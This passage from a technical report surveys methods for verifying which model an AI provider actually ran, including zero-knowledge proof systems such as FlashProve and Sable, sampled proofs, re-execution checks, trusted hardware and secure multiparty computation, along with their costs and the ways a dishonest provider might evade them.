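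LogUp, the lookup argument in Sable, adds fractions. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, where each number stands for an input-output pair, and the prover's record uses 3, 3 and 5. The prover declares that it used the table's entries 0, 2 and 1 times, respectively. The verifier picks a random number Z, say 7, and compares two sums of terms of the form 1/(Z − entry).

- The record gives 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.
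- The table, with the declared counts, gives 2/4 + 1/2 = 1.

If the record contained a 4, which is not in the table, the fraction 1/(Z − 4) would have no counterpart on the other side, so the sums would differ for almost every Z. The prover can prove the totals with more sumchecks, so the verifier doesn't have to add up the fractions.

In a finite field of characteristic p, p copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so a prover could hide a false value by using it p times. This matters in practice for Solberg because a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B makes 108 billion lookups, about 50 times p. Sable splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with its own counts and fewer than p lookups.

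### A hash in place of the verifier's questions

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends a random challenge, a number, after each step. That would be awkward for a provider with many customers, and the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, since the two sides could have agreed on the numbers in advance. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing everything it has committed to up to that point. Changing an entry of C would change r unpredictably, so the prover still can't fit C to r. Anyone can recompute the hashes later, so the user in June could pass the proof on to a journalist, who could check it without having taken part.

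The prover can now retry in private, changing some harmless detail until the hash gives a favourable challenge. A failure probability of one in a billion, which sounds safe in a live exchange, is too high when a computer can make billions of attempts. Sable therefore draws its challenges from larger fields, the smaller of which has about 2¹²⁴ elements, and Solberg puts the total soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³.

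### From an hour for GPT-2 to minutes for 400 billion weights

The early systems were general-purpose tools. ZKML, published in 2024, compiled a model into a circuit that existing proof software could handle. It took about an hour to prove one run of a model the size of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

Also in 2024, zkLLM used sumcheck for matrix operations, a lookup argument for the rest and a special protocol for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. It proved a run of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, returned to GPT-2 and, according to Solberg, cut its proving time to about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor with no GPU.

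Other researchers worked on proof size and on how much of the answer a proof covers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a DeepSeek model. The prover proves that it has checked an earlier proof, which keeps the final proof the same size however large the model is. *NANOZK* describes a separate constant-size proof for each layer. DeepProve (2026) covers all the tokens a model generates in reply to a prompt.

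Companies entered the field in 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable launched in August with $20 million in seed funding and said it had solved a problem others thought impossible. Attestable called its benchmarks alpha results and described two limitations, a 16,000-token window and integer matrix products, as temporary.

Anthropic published FlashProve in November. The table compares it with earlier and contemporary systems. The figures are Solberg's, except those for VerInf, an open-source system that had previously proved inference for the same Llama 4 model.

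| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 1 A100 | 803 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | 1 DGX Spark | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 1 H100 | 223 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |

Solberg divides these times by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. On that measure, FlashProve needs about a fiftieth of the time zkLLM needed two years earlier, although the newer GPU accounts for part of the gain. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

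The comparison with VerInf is less informative. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports a 5,500-fold improvement over earlier methods. That is roughly the ratio between VerInf's 14.3 hours and FlashProve's average of 9.3 seconds per request in a batch of 24. But VerInf proved one request at a time and ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much slower than an H100. FlashProve takes 58 seconds for a single request, which reduces the ratio to about 900 without adjusting for the hardware. FlashProve also improves greatly on VerInf's proof size of 93.6 gigabytes and checking time of 17.7 hours.

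### How FlashProve works

Anthropic staff and cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare developed FlashProve, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick because that model is large and has public weights. Anthropic described the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

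The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. A client downloads 6.5 megabytes once per commitment. For each request, the provider produces an 18.78-megabyte proof. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop would not be much slower.

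One commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, because each batch of proofs opens a few more encoded weights and the random numbers that hide the weights can cover only a limited number of openings. Solberg gives the maximum as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, a single H100 running continuously would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a provider generating proofs on thousands of GPUs would have to renew its commitment about once a day or more often.

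FlashProve is fast in large part because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, a small router sends each token to one of 128 specialised blocks, called experts, while one shared block handles every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights. The prover records only the experts that ran, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Anthropic's technical report. The proof also establishes that the router chose correctly, without revealing the choice to the verifier. Proving a conventional model with 400 billion weights would take far more computation because it would have no unused experts to leave out.

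The 232 gigabytes of weights don't fit on one GPU, so the prover keeps them in the server's main memory and loads them in segments. Proving requests together spreads the loading work, and the data for opening the commitment, over the batch. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists speeds of 17 tokens a second for one request, 111 for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64. Anthropic warns that the largest batch is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

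Anthropic used the serving program vLLM, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s, as the baseline for proving time. Per GPU, making the proofs took about 72 times as long as vLLM took to process the same requests, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. 孙 explains that these figures compare proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input all at once. Generating an answer token by token is slower than reading, so the overhead would be lower for a request with a long answer.

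In Solberg's tests, Sable's proving overhead depended heavily on the baseline. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a run that its own integer serving program completed in 1.86 seconds, about 50 times as long. The same proof took about 90 times as long as the run did on an optimised 8-bit server.

A proof can be inexpensive. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents on a GPU that costs $2.50 an hour. At that rate, FlashProve's 9.3-second proof would cost less than a cent. But inference costs far less than proving it. To prove every request, a provider would need about 70 GPUs for proofs for every GPU that now handles prefill, so some researchers propose proving only a random share of requests.

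### What a FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, most of which may be the user's prompt. Under the default policy, a proof establishes only one fact about the output, that the next token after the window is the one the committed integer model scores highest. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

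FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply. This took no measurable extra time in Anthropic's tests, and 孙 reports a rate of 39 checked reply tokens a second. Solberg points out that the test for each token is looser than under the default policy, because the token need not be the model's first choice. A dishonest provider therefore has some freedom over the wording.

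Several features of an ordinary chat service remain outside both policies.

- **Length.** The window holds at most 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text. Sable handles up to 16,384.
- **Random choice of words.** Most services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and FlashProve does not check that step. Sable does, with a random seed that depends on a number supplied by the client.
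- **The end of the reply.** If a provider cuts an answer short, FlashProve accepts the fragment as a shorter reply. Solberg made the stopping rule part of what Sable proves.
- **The prompt and the architecture.** The provider sees the user's prompt as usual, and the proof does not hide the model's architecture, which many developers treat as a trade secret.

The proof also arrives after the answer. The provider replies at once, and separate hardware later repeats the computation and generates the proof. If an attacker has tampered with a reply, the user may act on it before the check fails.

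The proof can be made on different hardware from the hardware that served the answer, because an output claim requires only proof that the weights and the input lead to this output. The proof does not establish completeness. As 孙 notes, a regulator who receives proofs of inference still can't rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

Anthropic also suggests that, before releasing code, a developer could prove that a given model had used at least a million tokens looking for a vulnerability and found none. At 39 checked tokens a second, the proofs would take about seven hours on one H100. With the current window, though, the model could examine only a small piece of code at a time.

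### The integer-surrogate objection

FlashProve proves statements about an integer model that Anthropic derived from a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick. Providers normally serve models in floating point, so the integer model stands in for the served one, and the two sometimes choose different tokens.

If the served model and the surrogate produce different tokens, an honest provider cannot prove its own answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this a more fundamental problem than cost. Solberg reports that Anthropic compared the surrogate's top-ranked token with the 16-bit model's on two sets of text and found that they differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

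If each token of a 100-token answer independently had a 6.8% chance of a mismatch, the surrogate would agree with the whole answer less than once in a thousand times. Agreement is probably more frequent in practice, because a model's predictions are usually more confident on text it is generating than on encyclopedia articles, which the test used. Still, a provider that serves the 16-bit model and proves the integer one should expect many failures. A user who dismisses these failures as rounding errors would also miss a provider switching models for a few per cent of requests.

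Song adds that failures to produce a proof leak information. Whether a proof is possible depends on hidden numbers inside the model, for example on whether two tokens had almost equal scores. A customer who sends enough requests and notes which ones come back without a proof learns something about those numbers, even if each proof on its own reveals nothing. Song instead proposes checking random samples of the floating-point computation within set tolerances, which provides less certainty.

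The provider could instead serve the integer model, so that the proof and the answer always match. Solberg took this approach and measured how the integer model differs from the 16-bit one. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer model scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. Common 8-bit versions lost at most 0.4 percentage points on either test and agreed with the 16-bit model at about 94% to 96% of positions. Customers already accept 8-bit versions, so they might tolerate the extra loss, especially since part of it could be fixed. Solberg traced more than a third of the gap in predictive accuracy to the rounding of two sets of numbers in the attention step, and estimates that fixing this would make proofs 1.3 to 1.7 times slower.

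The objection is therefore strong against proofs for existing services and weaker against a provider willing to change what it serves. Even then, the audit would have to change, because, as Solberg stresses, a proof covers only the integer function and does not involve the original weights. If the auditor tested the 16-bit model in March, a perfect proof in June would apply to a model that nobody had tested. The auditor would have to test the integer version, or someone with access to both sets of weights would have to confirm that one came from the other. For an open model, anyone can confirm this by repeating the conversion.

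### What the user still has to trust

FlashProve's security rests on BLAKE2, a standard hash function with no known practical attack. Users should worry less about this assumption than about any other behind a zero-knowledge proof. zkLLM instead uses commitments based on elliptic curves, which keep its proofs short but would fail against a large quantum computer. According to Razzaq, Anthropic expects its hash-based design to withstand one.

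As with attestation, the user must get the commitment from the auditor or a public register, not from the developer. Solberg adds that the same register must fix the lookup tables and other constants, since a server that chose these could change what the model computes without changing its weights. If the provider puts a hidden system prompt before the question, the proof covers a longer text than the one the user sent, and a careful client must see the full text or reject the proof.

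Constantin reports that Claude helped to build FlashProve and that, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic had the main security guarantees proved in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. 杨 puts the Lean material at almost 400 megabytes, or 95.2% of the repository. Because Lean checks the steps, people need to read only the definitions and the theorems, to make sure that these describe the right protocol.

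The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also establish that a verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that fall under the soundness theorem. That verifier is slow, so most users would run a second one, written in C++, which has no such proof. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier handles ordinary proofs correctly. However, an attacker would look for an unusual file that the tests did not include. A user with a lot at stake could also run the Lean verifier.

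The protocol exists as a paper, a Lean formalisation and running code, and Pogorelec reports that the Anthropic team does not promise that all three match. Someone has to compare them by hand, and Anthropic supplies a visual guide to the Lean statements to help. If the Lean definition of a layer left out a step of the real model, for instance, every theorem could be correct and the user would still be checking the wrong function.

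No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters little for the user, because soundness holds against any prover, including a faulty or malicious one, and a bug in the prover would at worst leave an honest answer without a valid proof. The risk is greater for the developer, because the prover adds the random numbers that hide the weights. If it did this incorrectly, the proofs could pass every check while gradually revealing the weights.

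## Sampled proofs and re-execution: less certainty at lower cost

Proving every request with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much computation as processing the prompts. Checking a random sample takes far less, but the user in June may learn only how often the provider cheats, or only that most of the computation behind an answer was right.

### Proving one request in a thousand

The simplest scheme proves a few whole answers, which an outsider chooses after the provider can no longer change them.

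1. Every hour, the provider puts all its requests and answers into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
2. An outsider picks one request in 1,000, using a random number that the provider could not have predicted.
3. The provider proves the chosen answers. A missing proof counts as a failure.

If a provider knew in advance which requests would be checked, it would answer those with the right model and cheat on the rest. Users also have to check that their own conversations are in the tree, because otherwise the provider could leave out the false answers.

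At FlashProve's overhead, proving one request in 1,000 adds about 7% to 9% to the provider's computation, and less if the answers are long. Suppose the provider cheats on 1% of requests. Each proof then has a 99% chance of covering an honest answer, and the chance that 300 proofs all cover honest answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The outsider therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the provider.

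This probability depends on the number of proofs and hardly at all on the volume of traffic, so a large provider can prove a smaller share of its requests. Detecting rarer cheating takes more proofs, about 3,000 for the same 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on one request in 1,000.

The scheme is unlikely to catch a single targeted answer. If a developer deceives one customer once, for example by planting a flaw in code for a bank, the chance that the answer is sampled is 1 in 1,000. Even the provider that cheats on 1% of requests will have given about 3,000 false answers by the time it has made 300 proofs.

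Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection can still deter a rational provider if the penalty is severe. If a provider saves one cent each time it answers with a cheaper model and is caught once in every 1,000 times, any fine above $10 makes cheating unprofitable. But if the flaw in the bank's code is worth $1 million to the attacker, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion at the same detection rate. Sampling whole requests is therefore a reasonable defence against routine cost-cutting but a poor one against sabotage.

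A failed proof must also be good evidence of cheating, so a provider that uses FlashProve has to serve the integer model.

### Proving a few parts of an answer

A provider can instead prove a small part of the computation behind each answer. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong cut a model's run into chunks of about half a layer. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between chunks before a random challenge selects which chunks to prove. The provider also always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

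Lim and Yong ran this on Llama-2-70B, using a server without GPUs. The prover committed to 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. Two of the five were the fixed end chunks, and the other three were selected by the challenge from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 is wrong, the probability of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of checking the wrong chunk at least once.

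The probability is so low because nothing spreads the error. Solberg's encoding turns one changed weight into many changed values, but here a bad chunk doesn't make any other chunk bad, so a stronger proof of the other chunks would not help.

Proving requests together saves time but does not improve detection. On the small model TinyLlama, Lim and Yong proved 12 requests together in 182 seconds, about 6.5 times faster than their estimate for 12 separate proofs. But all 12 requests share one random selection, so they count as one audit.

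The challenge also has to come from outside the provider. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider can insert a false value, see which chunks the hash selects, and try a different false value if the altered chunk is among them. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. In their 70B setting, the first attempt would usually succeed, because the selection misses a single bad chunk 98% of the time. They propose that a service accept exactly one commitment per request, before anyone knows the challenge.

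Their prototype still proves an integer surrogate, and it does not hide the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, tries to remove both limitations.

### FlashProve-Next, step by step

Song samples the floating-point run that produced the answer.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rounding limits. The limits specify how far each type of operation may stray from the exact result.
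2. The model serves the request in its normal number format. Added code copies out the numbers that enter and leave each matrix multiplication and attention step.
3. After the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record with a Merkle tree.
4. A random challenge selects blocks of the computation and some of the generated tokens. A block that costs more to compute is more likely to come up.
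5. For each selected block, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, within the rounding limit. For each selected token, it proves that the committed rule for choosing words allowed that token.

Every check starts from numbers the served model used, so rounding differences do not build up across layers. An honest provider can therefore prove its answer if its chips and software stay within the limits.

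If blocks accounting for a share s of the compute are wrong, k random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Song's default setting is designed for s of at least one half, where the probability that 105 checks all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ challenges, looking for one that missed every bad block, would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion. Song uses 105 checks each for processing the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens, or 315 in total.

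Under the default threshold, a provider could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer, and the statement that the proof is meant to guarantee would still be true.

The checks would often catch smaller cheats anyway. If a tenth of the computation were wrong, 105 checks would miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider that computes its own challenges can make 64,000 attempts quickly, so a customer worried about small changes needs an outside challenge or a stricter threshold. A threshold of 10% takes 2,073 checks and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

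Song defends the default by arguing that common ways of saving money affect most of the computation. When a different small model replaced Qwen3-0.6B, 82% of the computation failed the checks. Rounding the weights to 4 bits made 68% fail.

A less obvious cheat exposed a flaw in this method of counting. Song skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing calculations. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so those checks passed. The cheat saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% of the computation appeared wrong. Song now also counts a block as wrong if the work that feeds it is wrong, up to three levels back, which catches the cheat.

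A deeper version of the attack still escapes detection. A provider could zero the earlier part of a conversation from about the seventh layer upwards. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt in an 80-layer model, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Song has not measured how much this would damage the answers and excludes the attack as too exotic. The exclusion may be reasonable for a commercial service, but a government checking a rival should not accept it.

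### What FlashProve-Next costs

Even with sampling, these proofs still require a lot of computation. Song's main result is for Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than 1/600 as many weights as Llama 4 Maverick. With an outside challenge and 153 checks, the full proving process took 570 seconds on one GPU, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The proof is 8 megabytes and takes about 11 seconds to check. FlashProve takes 58 seconds for a single request to the far larger Maverick, although it covers less of what a chat service does.

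Song also proved an answer from Qwen3-4B, but with only six checks. For a model with 30 billion weights, only one component has been tested so far, and that test reveals some of the weights.

The evidence on accuracy is better. Song tested 1.85 million blocks from five models, and no honest block exceeded its limit. In a separate test with 12 checks per answer, the verifier accepted an honest answer and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt.

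However, honest providers may have to change their settings to stay within the limits. By default, the widely used PyTorch library adds some partial sums at low precision, which made results exceed the limits by a factor of up to 39. Turning this off and calculating the final scores at higher precision reduced throughput by 1% to 3%. On Qwen3-4B, recording the computation reduced throughput by a further 1% to 13%.

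Because proving takes so much computation, Song expects a provider to record every answer but prove at most 1% of them. FlashProve-Next would then sample twice, and a single targeted answer would usually go undetected, as in the simpler scheme.

### A random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the cost much further by doing without a zero-knowledge proof. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function φ:

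aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

The provider commits to all these values, and the user already has a commitment to the weights. The verifier then follows a random path backwards.

1. It picks a neuron in the last layer.
2. The provider reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them.
3. The verifier checks the equation.
4. It picks one of the neurons that fed into this one and repeats the check, until it reaches the user's input.

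Checking isolated neurons worked poorly in the experiments because two related models behave almost identically in their early layers, so a random check there usually passes. A path always includes the late layers and connects the model's output to its input.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a full proof on the same machine. Revealing a value adds a few microseconds. Checking the proof takes 12 milliseconds instead of zkLLM's 2.4 seconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

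The protocol is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee. It relies on the observation that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in many of their internal values. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights are very similar. They also tried to forge internal values that would pass for the real model's, but none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting a forgery.

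Those experiments cover a provider that swaps models and a few ways of hiding the swap. A provider that can choose any output could concentrate its changes in a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one sampled path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including that neuron. Sampling more paths raises the chance of detection, but each one makes the proof larger and reveals more of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

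### Comparing the answer with a reference run

A verifier that has the weights can check a result by rerunning the model, provided it can distinguish rounding differences from cheating. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) at Prime Intellect describe a way to do this with very little data. They want strangers to be able to run open models for one another without having to trust each other.

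Just before a model chooses each token, it produces a list of numbers called the last hidden state. TOPLOC records only the largest of these numbers, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The provider encodes them as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full lists. The verifier then runs the model over the finished text and checks that the largest values match the recorded ones within set tolerances. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

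In tests with three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But the fingerprint shows only that the claimed model processed the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and then run the claimed model over it once to obtain a valid fingerprint, which Song calls "laundering".

*DiFR* can detect when a provider runs a model other than the one it advertises. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed for choosing tokens, so the verifier can compare the provider's tokens with those the advertised model would have picked. According to Song, when *DiFR* compares an honest run with one from a 4-bit model, it gives the 4-bit run the more suspicious score in over 99.9% of pairs.

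For both methods, the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and for *DiFR* it also needs the seed. A customer of a closed model has none of these. The developer could give them to an auditor, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor's report, and the developer would have to trust the auditor with the weights.

### Two servers and a referee

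In refereed delegation, several servers run the same computation, and the user needs only one of them to be honest. If two servers disagree, a referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point. If these match, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains, then reruns that step. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

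Verde, a system from 2025, applies this to machine learning. Honest servers must get exactly the same numbers, or the referee will find disputes where nobody cheated. Verde therefore uses a special software library. Song reports that the library slows 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

Every server needs all the weights, but the referee needs only those used in the disputed step. The method suits open models because unrelated companies can run them. For the March model, the developer would have to give the weights to an independent company. If the developer ran all the servers itself, they could all return the same false answer, leaving the referee no dispute to settle.

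### Re-running a sample inside trusted hardware

AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, keeps the weights with the provider and uses a TEE for the checking. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs at full speed. It divides the layers into blocks, stores the numbers that pass between blocks, and sends the client hashes of those numbers.

The client later chooses a block it has not revealed in advance. A TEE on the provider's premises loads the block's weights and stored numbers, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation. The client learns only whether the result matched within a tolerance. Because the TEE handles one block at a time, it can run on a common server processor whose protected memory is too small for the whole model. Smaller blocks also make detection more likely when the client checks the same share of the computation.

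The client does not need the weights and has to trust the maker of the TEE, but not the provider's GPUs or software. However, the provider may have physical access to the chip. As with the other sampling methods, a fault in an unchecked block goes unnoticed.

### When every bit has to match

AFTUNE, TOPLOC and FlashProve-Next all allow for rounding, which a dishonest provider could exploit, for example by hiding a message in small numerical choices or using unreported software. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this allowance is mostly unnecessary.

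Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran common serving software on several Nvidia GPUs without any special settings. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the model is split across GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests in the batch

The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference, except in a few models with weights stored as integers, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

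A provider could therefore record these five facts and let a verifier reproduce the run exactly. Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one whole number per step, or somewhat more if the server mixes prompt reading and answer writing in one batch. Alternatively, the provider could use software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Cankaya estimates that Thinking Machines' version of such software reduces throughput by about 20%, but also cites DeepSeek's report that its V4 model achieves the same determinism with minimal overhead. The 20% figure is therefore no longer a good estimate of the overhead that determinism requires.

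The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor. For an attention block of Qwen3-4B processing 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values.

If re-execution reproduces results exactly, the provider can commit to a hash of a single late hidden state, and any change to the earlier calculation that alters this state makes the check fail. Rounding then also becomes evidence of which chip and software produced the answer. It can expose extra requests the provider secretly added to a batch, but not reliably. In Cankaya's own tests, some batch sizes gave identical results, and with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt.

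Checking a sample this way is affordable. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and a verifier that reruns 3,200 conversations a day, each 6,000 tokens long. These checks would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would keep about three large server processors busy, and imitating the GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many.

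The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, chips from other makers or training. It also does not specify who may hold the weights. Since it runs on ordinary processors, it could in principle run inside a TEE like the one AFTUNE uses. The client could then require an exact match, but would still have to trust the chipmaker.

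## Secure multiparty computation: splitting the model or the prompt among parties

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) does not depend on a chipmaker. Each party sees only random-looking shares, so the user in June could get an answer without showing the developer the question, and the developer could supply the weights without showing them to the user. An auditor and a developer could run a secret test on a secret model in the same way.

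Secure multiparty computation (MPC) requires the parties to send each other enormous amounts of data. Anyone whose model or prompt is split among the parties also has to trust them not to combine their pieces. Most MPC protocols give the user no evidence that the answer is correct.

### Computing with shares

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random shares that add up to it, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, here 101. To share the number 7, its owner picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 60, for party A and gives 48 to party B, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps around to 108 - 101 = 7. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever the secret is, so neither party learns anything about the secret from its own share.

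Suppose the owner of another secret, 5, shares it as 90 and 16. To add the two secrets, each party adds its own two shares, without having to exchange any messages. A gets 49, B gets 64, and 49 + 64 wraps around to 12.

Multiplication is harder, because (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) includes products such as 60 × 16, which combine a share from A with one from B. Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. Before the computation starts, someone gives the parties shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. These three numbers, called a Beaver triple, are 3, 4 and 12 in this example.

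| Number | A's share | B's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| y | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 50 | 54 | 3 |
| b | 20 | 85 | 4 |
| c | 70 | 43 | 12 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and sends the other the result. A sends 10 and B sends 95, so both learn that x − a = 4.
2. They do the same with y and b. A sends 70 and B sends 32, so both learn that y − b = 1.
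3. Since x = a + 4 and y = b + 1, the product xy equals c + 4b + 1a + 4·1, or 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.
4. Each party works out its part of this sum from its own shares, and A also adds the 4·1. A gets 2 and B gets 33, which add up to 35.

The opened differences, 4 and 1, reveal nothing about x and y as long as a and b stay secret. The parties can use each triple only once, because if they subtracted the same a from two secrets, anyone could compute the difference between the secrets from the opened numbers.

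### Why softmax costs more than matrix multiplication

The same formula works when x, y, a, b and c are matrices. To multiply two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, each party sends 50 million numbers in a single exchange, far fewer than the number of multiplications. Each party also computes two or three ordinary matrix products instead of one, work that a GPU handles well.

The other operations in a language model need more than addition and multiplication. Softmax needs exponentials and a division. GELU, a smooth curve that many models apply to each neuron's output, has to be approximated in pieces, so the parties must find out which piece applies. Normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, needs a square root and a division.

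Even a simple comparison takes extra work. A's share of 60 represents 7 if B holds 48, but 90 if B holds 30, so A can't tell whether the secret is below 50. To find out without revealing the secret, the parties need a special protocol, which often takes several rounds of messages. They face a similar problem after every matrix product. MPC usually represents fractions as scaled integers, and multiplying two of these doubles the number of digits after the point, so the parties have to remove the extra digits from a number that neither of them can see.

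These operations also occur very often. For an input of 128 tokens, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights computes 71 million activation values and 204,800 softmaxes. Matrix products account for most of the work in ordinary inference. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that the other operations account for most of the work when inference uses cryptography, so researchers have concentrated on approximating them.

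### Sharing a function: SIGMA and FuseFSS

Function secret sharing reduces the number of messages by splitting a function instead of a number. In its simplest form, it works like a pair of lookup tables. Suppose the parties need g(7) for some function g, and a dealer has already chosen a random mask of 40.

1. The dealer prepares a table in which entry 47 contains g(7), entry 48 contains g(8), and so on. It splits every entry into two random shares and gives each party one table of shares.
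2. During the computation, the parties open the masked input, 7 + 40 = 47. This reveals nothing, because they don't know the mask.
3. Each party looks up entry 47 in its own table and gets a share of g(7).

A full table for 50-bit numbers would have about a quadrillion entries. For functions with a simple structure, such as comparisons, function secret sharing replaces the table with a short key.

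*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a system for private inference on GPUs. The system also simplifies the functions themselves. Except for inputs close to zero, GELU is almost identical to ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The system therefore computes ReLU and corrects it with a table of only 256 entries.

In SIGMA's tests, two machines with one GPU each took 38 seconds and exchanged 18.9 gigabytes to run Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on a 128-token input. Like the provable models described earlier, SIGMA's model is an integer surrogate, but its integers are wide enough to keep its accuracy close to the original's. It scored 72.99% on a word-prediction test, compared with 73.14% for the floating-point model.

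The 38 seconds do not include the time needed to prepare the keys, and the parties need new keys for every run. Das and colleagues put the keys for this model at 419 gigabytes per query.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up the operations that SIGMA's designers programmed one by one. Its compiler turns each function into at most two steps of function secret sharing. One step makes all the comparisons the function needs, and the other retrieves the coefficients of the formula that applies to the input. On BERT and GPT-style models with up to 1.3 billion weights, FuseFSS ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, exchanged 9% to 16% less data and needed keys 20% to 24% smaller.

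FuseFSS made Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast. Those tests used inputs of 16 to 64 tokens, and the gain rose with length, so it might be larger for ordinary prompts. In SIGMA, the operations that FuseFSS improves took 56% of the running time on BERT-base, so even eliminating them would make that model only about 2.3 times as fast.

### Who must not collude

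SIGMA's two parties can be the user and the developer. Neither would want to give its secret to the other, so collusion between them is not a concern. In other settings, including the one Ma and colleagues study, the user splits the prompt between two servers. If the servers' operators pool their shares, they can recover each secret number with a single addition, and the user has no way to detect this.

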